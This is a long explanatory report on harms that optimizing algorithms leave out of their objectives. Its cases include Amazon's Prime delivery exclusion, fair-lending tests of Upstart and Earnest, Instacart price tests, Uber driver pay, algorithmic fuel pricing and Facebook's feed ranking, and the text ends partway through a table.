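In December 2024 the District of Columbia sued Amazon over Prime delivery in two ZIP codes, 20019 and 20020. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8* alleges that in June 2022 Amazon secretly stopped using its own trucks for Prime deliveries there, while still charging about 48,000 members the full price. Both areas are predominantly black, according to *Lawsuit* (Hadero, 2024). The attorney general also alleges that Amazon switched to outside carriers it knew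 would be slower and told customers who complained that the delays were a coincidence, according to Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024).

According to the complaint, more than 72 percent of Prime packages in the two ZIP codes arrived within two days in 2021, and as few as 24 percent did after the change. Across the District, the figure rose to 74 percent, so an operator that monitored only the District-wide figure would have seen an improvement.

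Amazon called the claims "categorically false" in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive. It said it had deliberately adjusted its operations to protect drivers, citing attacks on people delivering its packages. If that is true, Amazon protected one unoptimized outcome at the expense of another, and it could have told members about the change while still protecting drivers. The District wants the court to reverse the exclusion and award members damages. It is unclear whether the court has ruled. The status is "not known" for now, but it would be "measured and not acted on" if the District is right about what Amazon knew.

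### Stable schedules at Gap stores

Retailers often schedule staff to match forecast demand and avoid paying for idle hours. This hurts workers when their hours change from week to week or a manager cancels a shift at short notice. In 2015 New York's attorney general questioned the clothing chain Gap and other retailers about on-call shifts, for which workers had to keep time free without knowing whether they would work. Gap ended the practice and let researchers test whether steadier schedules would hurt its business.

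*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of an experiment in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. The researchers randomly assigned 19 stores to new scheduling practices and nine to a control group. Every store had already dropped on-call shifts and begun to post schedules two weeks ahead, so the comparison doesn't measure the effects of those two changes. The 19 stores introduced more consistent shifts from week to week, standard start and end times, an app for swapping shifts, and an informal promise of at least 20 hours a week for a core group of workers. Some also received extra staff at busy times.

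Sales rose by 3.3 percent relative to the control stores and labour hours fell by 1.8 percent, so sales per labour hour rose by about 5.1 percent. The same team's 2018 report put the median gain in sales at 7 percent, so the size of the effect depends on the estimation method. The researchers attribute the gain to stores keeping more of their experienced staff, who sell more. They also found that much of the instability came from head office's late changes to deliveries and promotions, not from customers.

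The result matters because in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, protecting an omitted outcome lowers the objective once the system has used up its slack. Gap's stores evidently had slack left. The company had been saving on idle hours while losing sales that a steadier workforce could have made. However, the experiment covered only one retailer and tested the practices as a package, so it cannot show which of them raised sales, or whether a much stricter guarantee of hours would have covered its cost.

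Amazon's job-rotation pilot gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When pickers began spending part of their shift on other work, the average rate fell from 300 to 260 items an hour, but by the end it was higher than when the pilot started. The pilot ran at a single warehouse for about three months, so something else may have caused the recovery. Still, it suggests that an operator should not judge how much a protection slows work from the first few weeks alone.

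It is not known whether Gap tracked schedule instability before the experiment. It could have used records in its scheduling system to calculate how much each worker's hours changed from week to week and how many shifts managers altered after posting them. Average hours per worker would not have revealed the problem, because the average stays the same when a manager moves a shift from one worker to another.

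## Credit: who is approved and at what interest rate

A lending model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or how much money a loan will return, and the lender uses that prediction to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. The objective doesn't include differences in approvals or rates between groups, for example Black and white applicants, so those gaps are unoptimized outcomes. They are also easy to overlook, because a rejected applicant cannot tell from one rejection whether the lender turns down one group more often than another.

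### Why a gap can widen as predictions improve

Suppose half of all applicants have a 4 percent chance of default and half have a 14 percent chance. An old model predicts 9 percent for everyone. Groups A and B are the same size, but 60 percent of A is low-risk, compared with 40 percent of B. If the lender accepts anyone with a predicted risk below 10 percent, it approves everyone using the old model, but only 60 percent of A and 40 percent of B using a perfectly accurate one. If the limit is 8 percent, it approves nobody using the old model and the same 60 and 40 percent using the accurate one. Better prediction reduces lending in the first case and increases it in the second, but in both it creates a 20-point gap in approval rates between the groups. Interest rates can diverge too, because the average predicted risk changes from 9 percent for both groups to 8 percent for A and 10 percent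 for B.

Girouard (2021), chief executive of the lending platform Upstart, told Congress that more accurate models lead to more approvals and lower rates, especially for Black and Hispanic applicants. But the gap between groups can widen even when approvals rise for everyone, as the second case shows. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) found that in US mortgage data, Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a switch to machine learning.

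### Upstart's approval gap

Upstart's model combines ordinary credit records with information about an applicant's education. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, concluded that people who had attended historically Black colleges or Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, test the model and publish the results. The last of the firm's four reports is *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

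Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' entrance-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment that made minority-serving colleges equal to the others on average. Relman Colfax did not test the effects of these changes.

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually have no record of an applicant's race or sex, so Relman Colfax used the estimates that Upstart already used in its own tests. According to *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the estimates of sex were based on first names, and those of race and national origin on surnames and addresses. Someone with a 50 percent estimated chance of being Black and a 50 percent chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group.

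The main measure was the *adverse impact ratio*, which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 40 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.8. Relman Colfax treated anything below 0.9 as a reason to look for a fairer model. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.9 in early 2021 and still was a year later, though the firm did not publish the exact figure. Upstart also approved women less often than men, but that ratio stayed above 0.9. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were below Relman Colfax's threshold for prices.

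An operator needs to watch approvals and interest rates together. Upstart's software turns predicted risk into an interest rate and rejects an applicant whose rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. A bank with a low maximum tends to show a larger approval gap and a smaller interest-rate gap, because it rejects applicants whom a bank with a higher maximum would approve at high rates.

The ratio is deliberately not adjusted for creditworthiness. Even if one credit score predicts default well, another might predict it equally well with a smaller gap, and adjusting for the first score would hide that possibility. A low ratio is therefore a reason to look for a better model, but it does not establish unlawful discrimination.

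Upstart's own tests for early 2021 showed the same gap. The closest tracking status is "measured and not acted on", because there is no record that Upstart changed its model in response before Relman Colfax reported the gap in November 2021. That status is a little harsh, since Upstart was already researching alternatives. Upstart later called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

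### How much accuracy to give up

To find a fairer model, the monitor's team trained many versions with different inputs and settings, then measured each version's prediction error and approval ratios. A version could slightly worsen one group's ratio if that ratio stayed above 0.9. In the firm's hypothetical example, raising the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 would justify a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 for women.

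Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two candidate models. The table compares them with the model Upstart was using.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.9 or above |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7 percent more | 10.5 percent more |
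| Investors' expected profit | 3.6 percent lower | 12.2 percent lower |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either candidate model would have raised its direct income, while the lenders and investors who fund the loans would have borne the expected loss. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right. But all three models predicted too many defaults when the team checked them against older loans, so the true loss might be smaller. The estimates also leave out the applicants Upstart rejected, whose repayment nobody could observe.

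Relman Colfax favoured Model 2 because of how the firm defined acceptable accuracy. Upstart tests a model by dividing past loans into batches, then predicting each batch with a model trained on the others. The average error over five batches had a standard error of 10 points, so Relman Colfax accepted any fairer model whose average error was no more than 10 points worse. Relman Colfax reasoned that Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty when it launched its model.

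Upstart compares the two models directly on the same batches. This is the better way to learn whether one is less accurate, because an unusually difficult batch affects both. Relman Colfax's allowance also has an odd property, which is that it shrinks to about 5 points if the test uses 15 batches, although nothing about the business has changed. But a direct comparison can detect a difference too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on held-out loans from the same years as its training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. (The team had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs, which makes this result less convincing.)

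The disagreement is about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, and no measure of statistical noise can settle that. An operator could instead set a *non-inferiority margin* for accuracy, the largest drop it will accept, before looking at any alternatives. Some lenders already do something similar. In an example from Relman Colfax, a lender might limit the fall in a standard accuracy measure to 5 percent because it tolerates the same fall before rebuilding a model.

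Upstart adopted most of Relman Colfax's recommendations, including the 0.9 threshold and a search for alternatives whenever a ratio falls below it, but rejected the accuracy standard. It argued that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy, and the profit estimates give that argument some support. Relman Colfax replied that a lender which accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model, because it has already tuned its existing model for accuracy. Upstart said in a joint statement it published that its own alternative could substantially reduce approval gaps, but the monitor did not check this.

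Upstart never adopted Model 2, partly because it had replaced the original model before the analysis was finished. The data came from early 2021, and the report appeared in September 2022. A lender that frequently updates its model needs a test it can rerun at every update, which the firm ended up recommending.

### Earnest's missing tests

Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest, a student loan company, after investigating its models and its human underwriters. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the state's central allegation was that Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects. The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested the effect of particular inputs or checked its underwriters' individual decisions for fair-lending problems. Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing in the settlement.

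Until September 2017, Earnest used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college as one input for refinancing loans. The state alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, but did not quantify the difference. It also alleged that Earnest built a later model partly to reproduce its underwriters' earlier decisions, which the state considered arbitrary. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card.

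Earnest's written policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion was fair, but according to the state the officer never received a certificate. Earnest's records of why it rejected people were also unreliable. Employees chose reasons from a menu that at times omitted some of the educational factors in the model, so they picked a different reason. Anyone who monitored rejections by counting those reasons would have missed the role of education.

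If the state is right, the tracking status is "not measured", and it was the attorney general's investigation that found the problem. The settlement requires Earnest to:

- Test its lending models for fairness every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee.
- Keep an inventory of its models, with the data, settings and test results for each.
- Record each application's inputs, prediction, decision and price, and whether any resulting loan was repaid.
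- Give employees a way to report suspected bias without retaliation.

Earnest must also report regularly on its compliance, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Testing after trigger events is probably the most useful part for other operators, because an annual test alone could leave a faulty update in use for most of a year.

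### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other people reported similar differences, including a co-founder of Apple, who said his limit was higher than his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which made the lending decisions, raised both wives' limits within days.

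The New York State Department of Financial Services then examined nearly 400,000 applications from the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no unlawful discrimination. Goldman Sachs could also explain every decision that people had complained to the department about. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

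This is good evidence against the original accusation, but it is narrower than the evidence from the Upstart tests. The regulator compared applicants with similar credit records and did not publish the overall difference between women's and men's approvals or limits. A lender could therefore pass New York's test and still have an approval ratio below 0.9. The regulator also acknowledged that credit records can reflect past discrimination.

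The complaints did reveal that applicants could not find out why they had received a particular limit and had to wait six months to appeal. Goldman Sachs dropped the waiting period after the publicity. The tracking status for a gap between women and men is "not known" because the regulator found that the bank had a programme to prevent such gaps, but the regulator did not describe what the programme measured. No harm of that kind was confirmed.

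### Mortgage rates

Outsiders can study mortgages more easily because US lenders have to report data on individual loans, including the race that borrowers give. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and colleagues, circulated in 2019 and published in 2022) examines mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that absorb the loss if a borrower defaults. The companies charge lenders for this guarantee according to a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Two borrowers in the same cell therefore pose the same credit risk to the lender, so credit risk can't explain a difference in their rates.

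The 2019 version estimated that Black and Latino borrowers paid interest rates 0.079 percentage points higher on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points higher on refinancing. It also estimated that the gap was about 40 percent smaller at algorithmic lenders than at conventional ones. But in the published version, the two kinds of lender had similar gaps on these loans, though algorithmic lenders had smaller gaps on some government-insured loans.

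Other researchers have questioned whether the interest rate is the right thing to measure. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2021) also found rate gaps, in government-insured loans, but differences in *discount points*, the fees a borrower can pay up front for a lower rate, offset them. An operator that monitored only rates would have reported a gap that disappears once those fees are counted. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) found that recorded risk factors explained most of the difference in denial rates and left one or two percentage points unexplained. Researchers at universities and the Federal Reserve made these estimates, and it is not known whether individual lenders track these outcomes.

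### What US rules require in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. For decades, regulators held that the ban covered *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral policy harms one group more than another and either lacks a good enough business reason or could be replaced by a less harmful policy that serves the business as well. Regulation B, which implements the act, had referred to this "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026).

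The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reversed that position in April 2026 with a new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21. The rule states that the act does not recognize the effects test, but it keeps the ban on treating people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex (KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*). The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026)). It is unclear whether courts will accept the new reading (Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026)).

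Banking supervisors loosened their expectations in the same month. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaces 2011 guidance on how banks should check their models. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it (Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026)). The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models (Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026)), so it applies to conventional credit-scoring models.

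Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. Relman Colfax had cited that bulletin to support replacing an input with one that predicts about as well and has a less discriminatory effect.

These federal changes neither forbid nor require lenders to measure approval gaps. Under the old rules, regulators never prescribed a precise testing method, and lenders tested largely because they could be held liable for what they failed to find. That risk is now lower, and lenders may worry that their own test results could be used against them.

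Mortgage lenders still have a legal reason to test for disparate impact. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and the CFPB's rule concerns a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. States can also act under their own laws. Massachusetts based part of its case against Earnest on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but it also alleged that using the college default rate was an unfair practice under state consumer law, which the new federal rule does not change.

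## Pricing: gaps between customers, workers' pay and market-wide prices

Companies that sell loans, groceries, taxi rides or petrol use software to set prices. The software usually optimizes revenue or profit, which leaves out at least three kinds of outcome. Customers may pay different prices for the same thing. Workers may earn less on a platform such as Uber, which sets drivers' pay as well as passengers' fares. Prices may also rise across a whole market when competing sellers all adopt such software. A company could find the first two outcomes in its own records, but the third depends on what its rivals do.

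### Different prices for different customers

In 2015 the test-preparation company Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online tutoring package, depending on the customer's ZIP code. Reporters at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica compared prices across the country with census data and found that Asians were almost twice as likely as other people to get a higher price (Angwin, Mattu and Larson 2015, *The Tiger Mom Tax*). Customers in wealthy areas also tended to get higher prices, but so did those in Asian neighbourhoods with lower incomes.

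Princeton Review replied that it set prices by region, based on its costs and local competition, so any group concentrated in places like New York would face higher prices more often. That is plausible, and ProPublica did not show that the company used race. But a rule that does not use race can still produce a gap, as Amazon's delivery areas did, and Princeton Review could have found this one by comparing its price map with the same census data. The tracking status is "not known" because the company did not say whether it had made that comparison. ProPublica knew who lived in each area but not who bought tutoring, so its figures show the prices offered, not what Asian customers paid.

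Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, varied its prices as an experiment. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software shows shoppers different prices to learn how they respond. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 percent. It also told retailers that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment and that the effect on each shopper was "negligible".

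Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports an outside test of that claim. Groundwork, a progressive think tank, ran the test with the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025, volunteers filled identical baskets of 18 to 20 items from the same store at the same time, then sent in screenshots of the prices. The researchers repeated this for three Safeway stores and two Target stores. Of the 437 participants, 193 sent data complete enough to analyse.

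About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23 percent. At one Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Differences partly cancelled out over a whole basket, so totals varied by about 7 percent. Most shoppers were in a group that saw the same price for every item. At the Target in Saint Paul, about a quarter of shoppers saw the lowest total, $81.24, and 5 percent saw the highest, $86.78.

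Groundwork estimates that such differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7 percent of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends. That figure is probably too high for most families, because a household would have to get the expensive basket all year to pay that much extra. Each volunteer took part in one test, so the researchers could not tell whether the same people kept getting high prices. If the software reassigns shoppers at random from time to time, much of the difference would average out.

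The test also could not show whether the experiments raised the average bill. Instacart said most customers see the standard price. At the Seattle Safeway, 62 percent of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers. If that was the standard price, the other 38 percent saw a discount.

The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. That fits the company's statement that it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal or demographic data. But the volunteers were not a representative sample, and each store had only about 39 usable responses, so the study could have missed a difference affecting a small group. Instacart also said that food manufacturers advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide who gets a discount. At one Safeway, every shopper saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out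 "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so the discount looked bigger to some shoppers than to others.

Customers may object to price differences even when they are random. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,240 US adults, 72 percent of those who had used Instacart in the past year did not want it to charge people different prices for any reason (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). An operator that checked only for racial or income gaps would have missed this objection.

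It was also unclear who should have been monitoring the prices. Instacart said that retailers set their own prices and that only ten of them ran such tests. But Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large to make that charge.

On December 22, 2025, Instacart said it was ending the program (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025). Retailers can no longer use its technology to charge different shoppers different prices for the same groceries (Consumer Reports, *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*). Instacart must have known that prices differed, since its software assigned them. It is not known whether the company tracked how much extra any household paid over a year. It could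 have used its order records to calculate that amount and how long each shopper stayed in a higher-priced group.

### What Uber drivers earn

Until 2023, Uber's UK fares depended on a trip's time and distance, and the company kept a fixed 25 percent. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. Uber now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors such as location, time of day and the chance of a cancellation, so its share varies from trip to trip. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

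Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, got around this by using people's legal right in the UK to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that campaigns for gig workers, requested these records for 258 Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The University of Oxford researchers matched payments to trips by their timestamps. They also held a session with 15 drivers to decide what to measure, and the drivers asked about waiting time and Uber's share of fares.

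In the table, the change in hourly pay is from the year before dynamic pricing to the year after. Pay is adjusted for inflation, and costs such as fuel and insurance have not been deducted.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, counting all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, counting only trips and driving to pick-ups | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25 percent | 25 percent |
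| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25 percent | 29 percent |

The measured fall in pay depends on whether waiting counts as work. Pay fell by 14 percent if it does, as a UK employment tribunal decided it should, but by only 3 percent on Uber's definition, which excludes waiting. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Extra drivers cost Uber little while they wait, so a measure that excludes waiting misses the part of drivers' time that the company has least reason to protect.

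Uber's mean share of each fare can also fail to show a change in its share of the total money. If Uber keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 percent. Binns and colleagues found in the trip records that Uber took a larger share of more expensive fares, sometimes over half, and lost money on some other trips. The amount it kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 before February 2022 to £11.70 after dynamic pricing began.

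Averages also conceal differences between drivers. As a group, the 114 drivers with records for both years earned £18.52 an hour before the change and £17.07 after it, but 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

The audit is weaker evidence that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. The number of drivers, passenger demand and traffic were also changing, and the researchers say they cannot separate these effects. British retail prices were rising by more than 10 percent a year in early 2023, so flat pay rates alone could explain much of the fall in real pay. The 258 drivers come from a workforce of about 100,000, and drivers who sign up with a campaign group may have had worse experiences than others.

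The researchers also tested whether drivers could still use experience to judge what a trip would pay. They trained a model on one year's trips and used it to predict the next year's pay. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. This collapse is hard to interpret because a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023, which is odd if dynamic pricing had made old experience useless. Uber changed how it recorded fares in February 2022, which may explain part of the collapse. By 2024, the previous year's trips again predicted pay well.

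Uber said that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some of the claims were "totally false", according to BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It added that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, and that its average weekly share has been stable for several years. The audit also found a stable average, but its criticism concerns the variation around that average. Uber also told the trade publication TaxiPoint that UK drivers took home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier (*Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). Total pay can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer hours.

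Uber publicly defends itself with an average. Its internal records cover every trip, but nobody outside the company knows which summaries its managers look at, so the status is "not known". A useful early measure would have been the same drivers' hourly pay, including waiting time, before and after the launch, along with the share whose pay fell.

### Higher prices across a market

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues, circulated in 2020 and published in 2024) examines German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. German stations must report every price change to the competition authority, so the economists had detailed prices for the whole country. They did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to adjust its prices more often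 and react faster to its rivals.

In the 2020 version, a station's margin, the difference between its retail price and the wholesale cost, rose by about 9 percent on average after it adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by about 28 percent when both did. The increase began about a year after the second station adopted it.

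The economists suggest that the algorithms gradually learned not to undercut each other. A station gains customers from a price cut only until its rival matches it, and software can match it within minutes. Two programs that learn this could settle on a high price without any agreement between their owners. The delay fits that explanation, but the economists could not inspect the software.

A single seller could not have discovered this from its own dashboard. Suppose a chain tries the software at half of its stations while its rivals still set prices by hand. The trial shows no effect on margins. Once the rivals adopt the software too, margins rise, which the chain counts as a success. Sales may not fall either, since drivers cannot find cheaper petrol nearby. Detecting the harm requires comparing places where every seller uses the software with places where only some do.

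A competition authority is well placed to make that comparison, as is a software supplier, which knows who its customers are. Rival chains could break competition law by exchanging information about margins. A chain acting alone can at least treat a lasting rise in its own margins, in places where its rivals have also automated, as a reason to investigate.

The estimates depend on correctly identifying which stations adopted. Stations also chose whether to adopt, perhaps because local conditions were already changing. To reduce that problem, the economists predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, since a head office's decision is less likely to reflect conditions at one station. It is not known whether the chains or their suppliers tracked the effect. Academic economists found it using data that a public authority required stations to report.

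### Airbnb's pricing tool

Outside auditors often look for harm, but in one case pricing software reduced a gap, at least for the people who used it. In 2015 the home-rental platform Airbnb introduced a tool that hosts can turn on to adjust their nightly price to demand. Zhang, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, studied how the tool affected Black and white hosts' revenue.

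Before the tool was introduced, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with similar properties in similar locations. Hosts who adopted it charged 5.7 percent less per night on average but earned 8.6 percent more per day, because they got more bookings. The gap between Black and white adopters was 71.3 percent smaller, which would bring it to about $3.50 a day. But Black hosts were much less likely to adopt the tool, and the gap across all hosts grew.

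An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the tool adds $10 a day to a white host's revenue and $14 to a Black host's, but half of white hosts use it and only a quarter of Black hosts do.

| Average daily revenue | White hosts | Black hosts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hosts, before the tool | $60 | $50 | $10 |
| Hosts who use the tool | $70 | $64 | $6 |
| All hosts, after the tool | $65 | $53.50 | $11.50 |

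An operator that measured the tool's effect only on its users would conclude that the tool had reduced inequality. The operator would also need to measure revenue for everyone who could have used the tool, and the share of each group that did. Here the remedy might be to persuade more Black hosts to try the tool rather than to change how it sets prices.

The tool itself may also need changes. Zhang and colleagues found that its recommendations did not depend on a host's race, but they argue that guest demand does. A tool that ignores this difference can set prices further from the most profitable level for Black hosts than for white hosts. Some of the extra revenue may not come from the tool, because hosts chose when to adopt it and may have improved their listings in the same month. Whether Airbnb was tracking host revenue by race is "not known", and here too academics reported the gap.

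### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, proposed a policy on *personalized pricing*, the use of personal data to charge each customer what a company thinks that person will pay. The policy would require companies to disclose clearly that they personalize prices and what types of data they use. The FTC acknowledged that it cannot ban the practice in all circumstances, but warned that companies that hide it may be breaking the law (Durbin 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*).

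A company would not learn from disclosure whether one group pays more than another. Groundwork makes a related criticism of a New York law that requires sellers to announce when an algorithm has used personal data to set a price, because the notice does not show whether the data raised or lowered the price. The FTC's definition also might not cover tests like Instacart's, if the company really assigned prices at random. But in its proposal the FTC warns retailers not to imply that a price is the same for everyone when it is not.

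Comparing prices for identical items can miss some of the harm. Durbin recounts a hypothetical from a January 2025 FTC report, in which a website identifies a shopper as a new parent and puts the more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. Even if each thermometer cost the same for all customers, new parents would still tend to spend more. An operator would have to compare what each group sees first and what it pays.

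On October 28, 2026, the FTC announced orders requiring Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to describe the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices (*FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation Inquiry*, FTC, 2026). The ride and delivery companies must do the same for workers' pay. The commission suspects that some pay offers depend on drivers' phone use or on which offers they accepted before. James stresses that the orders are part of a market study, not accusations of lawbreaking.

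An earlier FTC study, begun in 2024, questioned eight firms that supply pricing tools and advice. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson closed that study, and the commission now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from it (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Questioning the sellers themselves should produce better evidence, and could test, for example, Instacart's statement that it uses no personal data to set prices. But a list of the inputs used to set pay would not show what Uber's drivers earn per hour when waiting time is included, or whether anyone at Uber calculates that figure. Each company has 45 days to reply after receiving its order, so the answers are due from mid-December 2026.

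## Recommendation: wellbeing, division and unequal delivery

Uber could calculate its drivers' hourly pay from records it already keeps. A social media company has no record of whether its users slept badly or came to despise people who vote differently. It records what they click and how long they watch, but its software optimizes much the same things.

### How a feed ranks posts

A *recommender system* decides which posts, videos or ads each user sees, and in what order. It usually predicts how likely the user is to react to each item in each of several ways. In April 2023, for example, Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A typical system multiplies each prediction by a weight,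 adds up the results to score each item, and shows the highest-scoring items first.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10, whether the reply is friendly or furious. A friend's holiday photo has a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post insulting a political party has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 4 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 and appears first.

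The score also leaves out how people feel after seeing a post, whether they would have chosen it themselves, and what they come to think of each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's imaginary recommender also omitted community well-being. When the system delivers ads, the score doesn't record who never sees an ad for a job or a flat.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook gave more weight to comments, reactions and reshares, especially between friends and relatives. It called the new goal "meaningful social interactions" and said talking to other people was better for users than passive viewing. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal described leaked internal documents about the results. Facebook's researchers had found that publishers and political parties were posting angrier material because it now did better, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually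 common among reshared posts.

Staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook did this for civic and health information, but according to an internal email, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would not extend the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. In August 2021 Facebook said it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. The company told the Journal that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

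That answer is reasonable about where the divisions came from, but the researchers' narrower finding was that the change rewarded angry posts. The status "measured and not acted on" fits best, although Facebook did act for some subjects. The leaked documents are a selection, and others might show that Facebook did more. The main metric could not have revealed the problem, because an angry argument in the comments also counted as interaction. Facebook had tried to build wellbeing into its objective but had chosen a poor proxy for it.

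### Hostility on Twitter

Milli and colleagues tested what an engagement-based feed adds to a user's own choice of whom to follow. In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking system picked for them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

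The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
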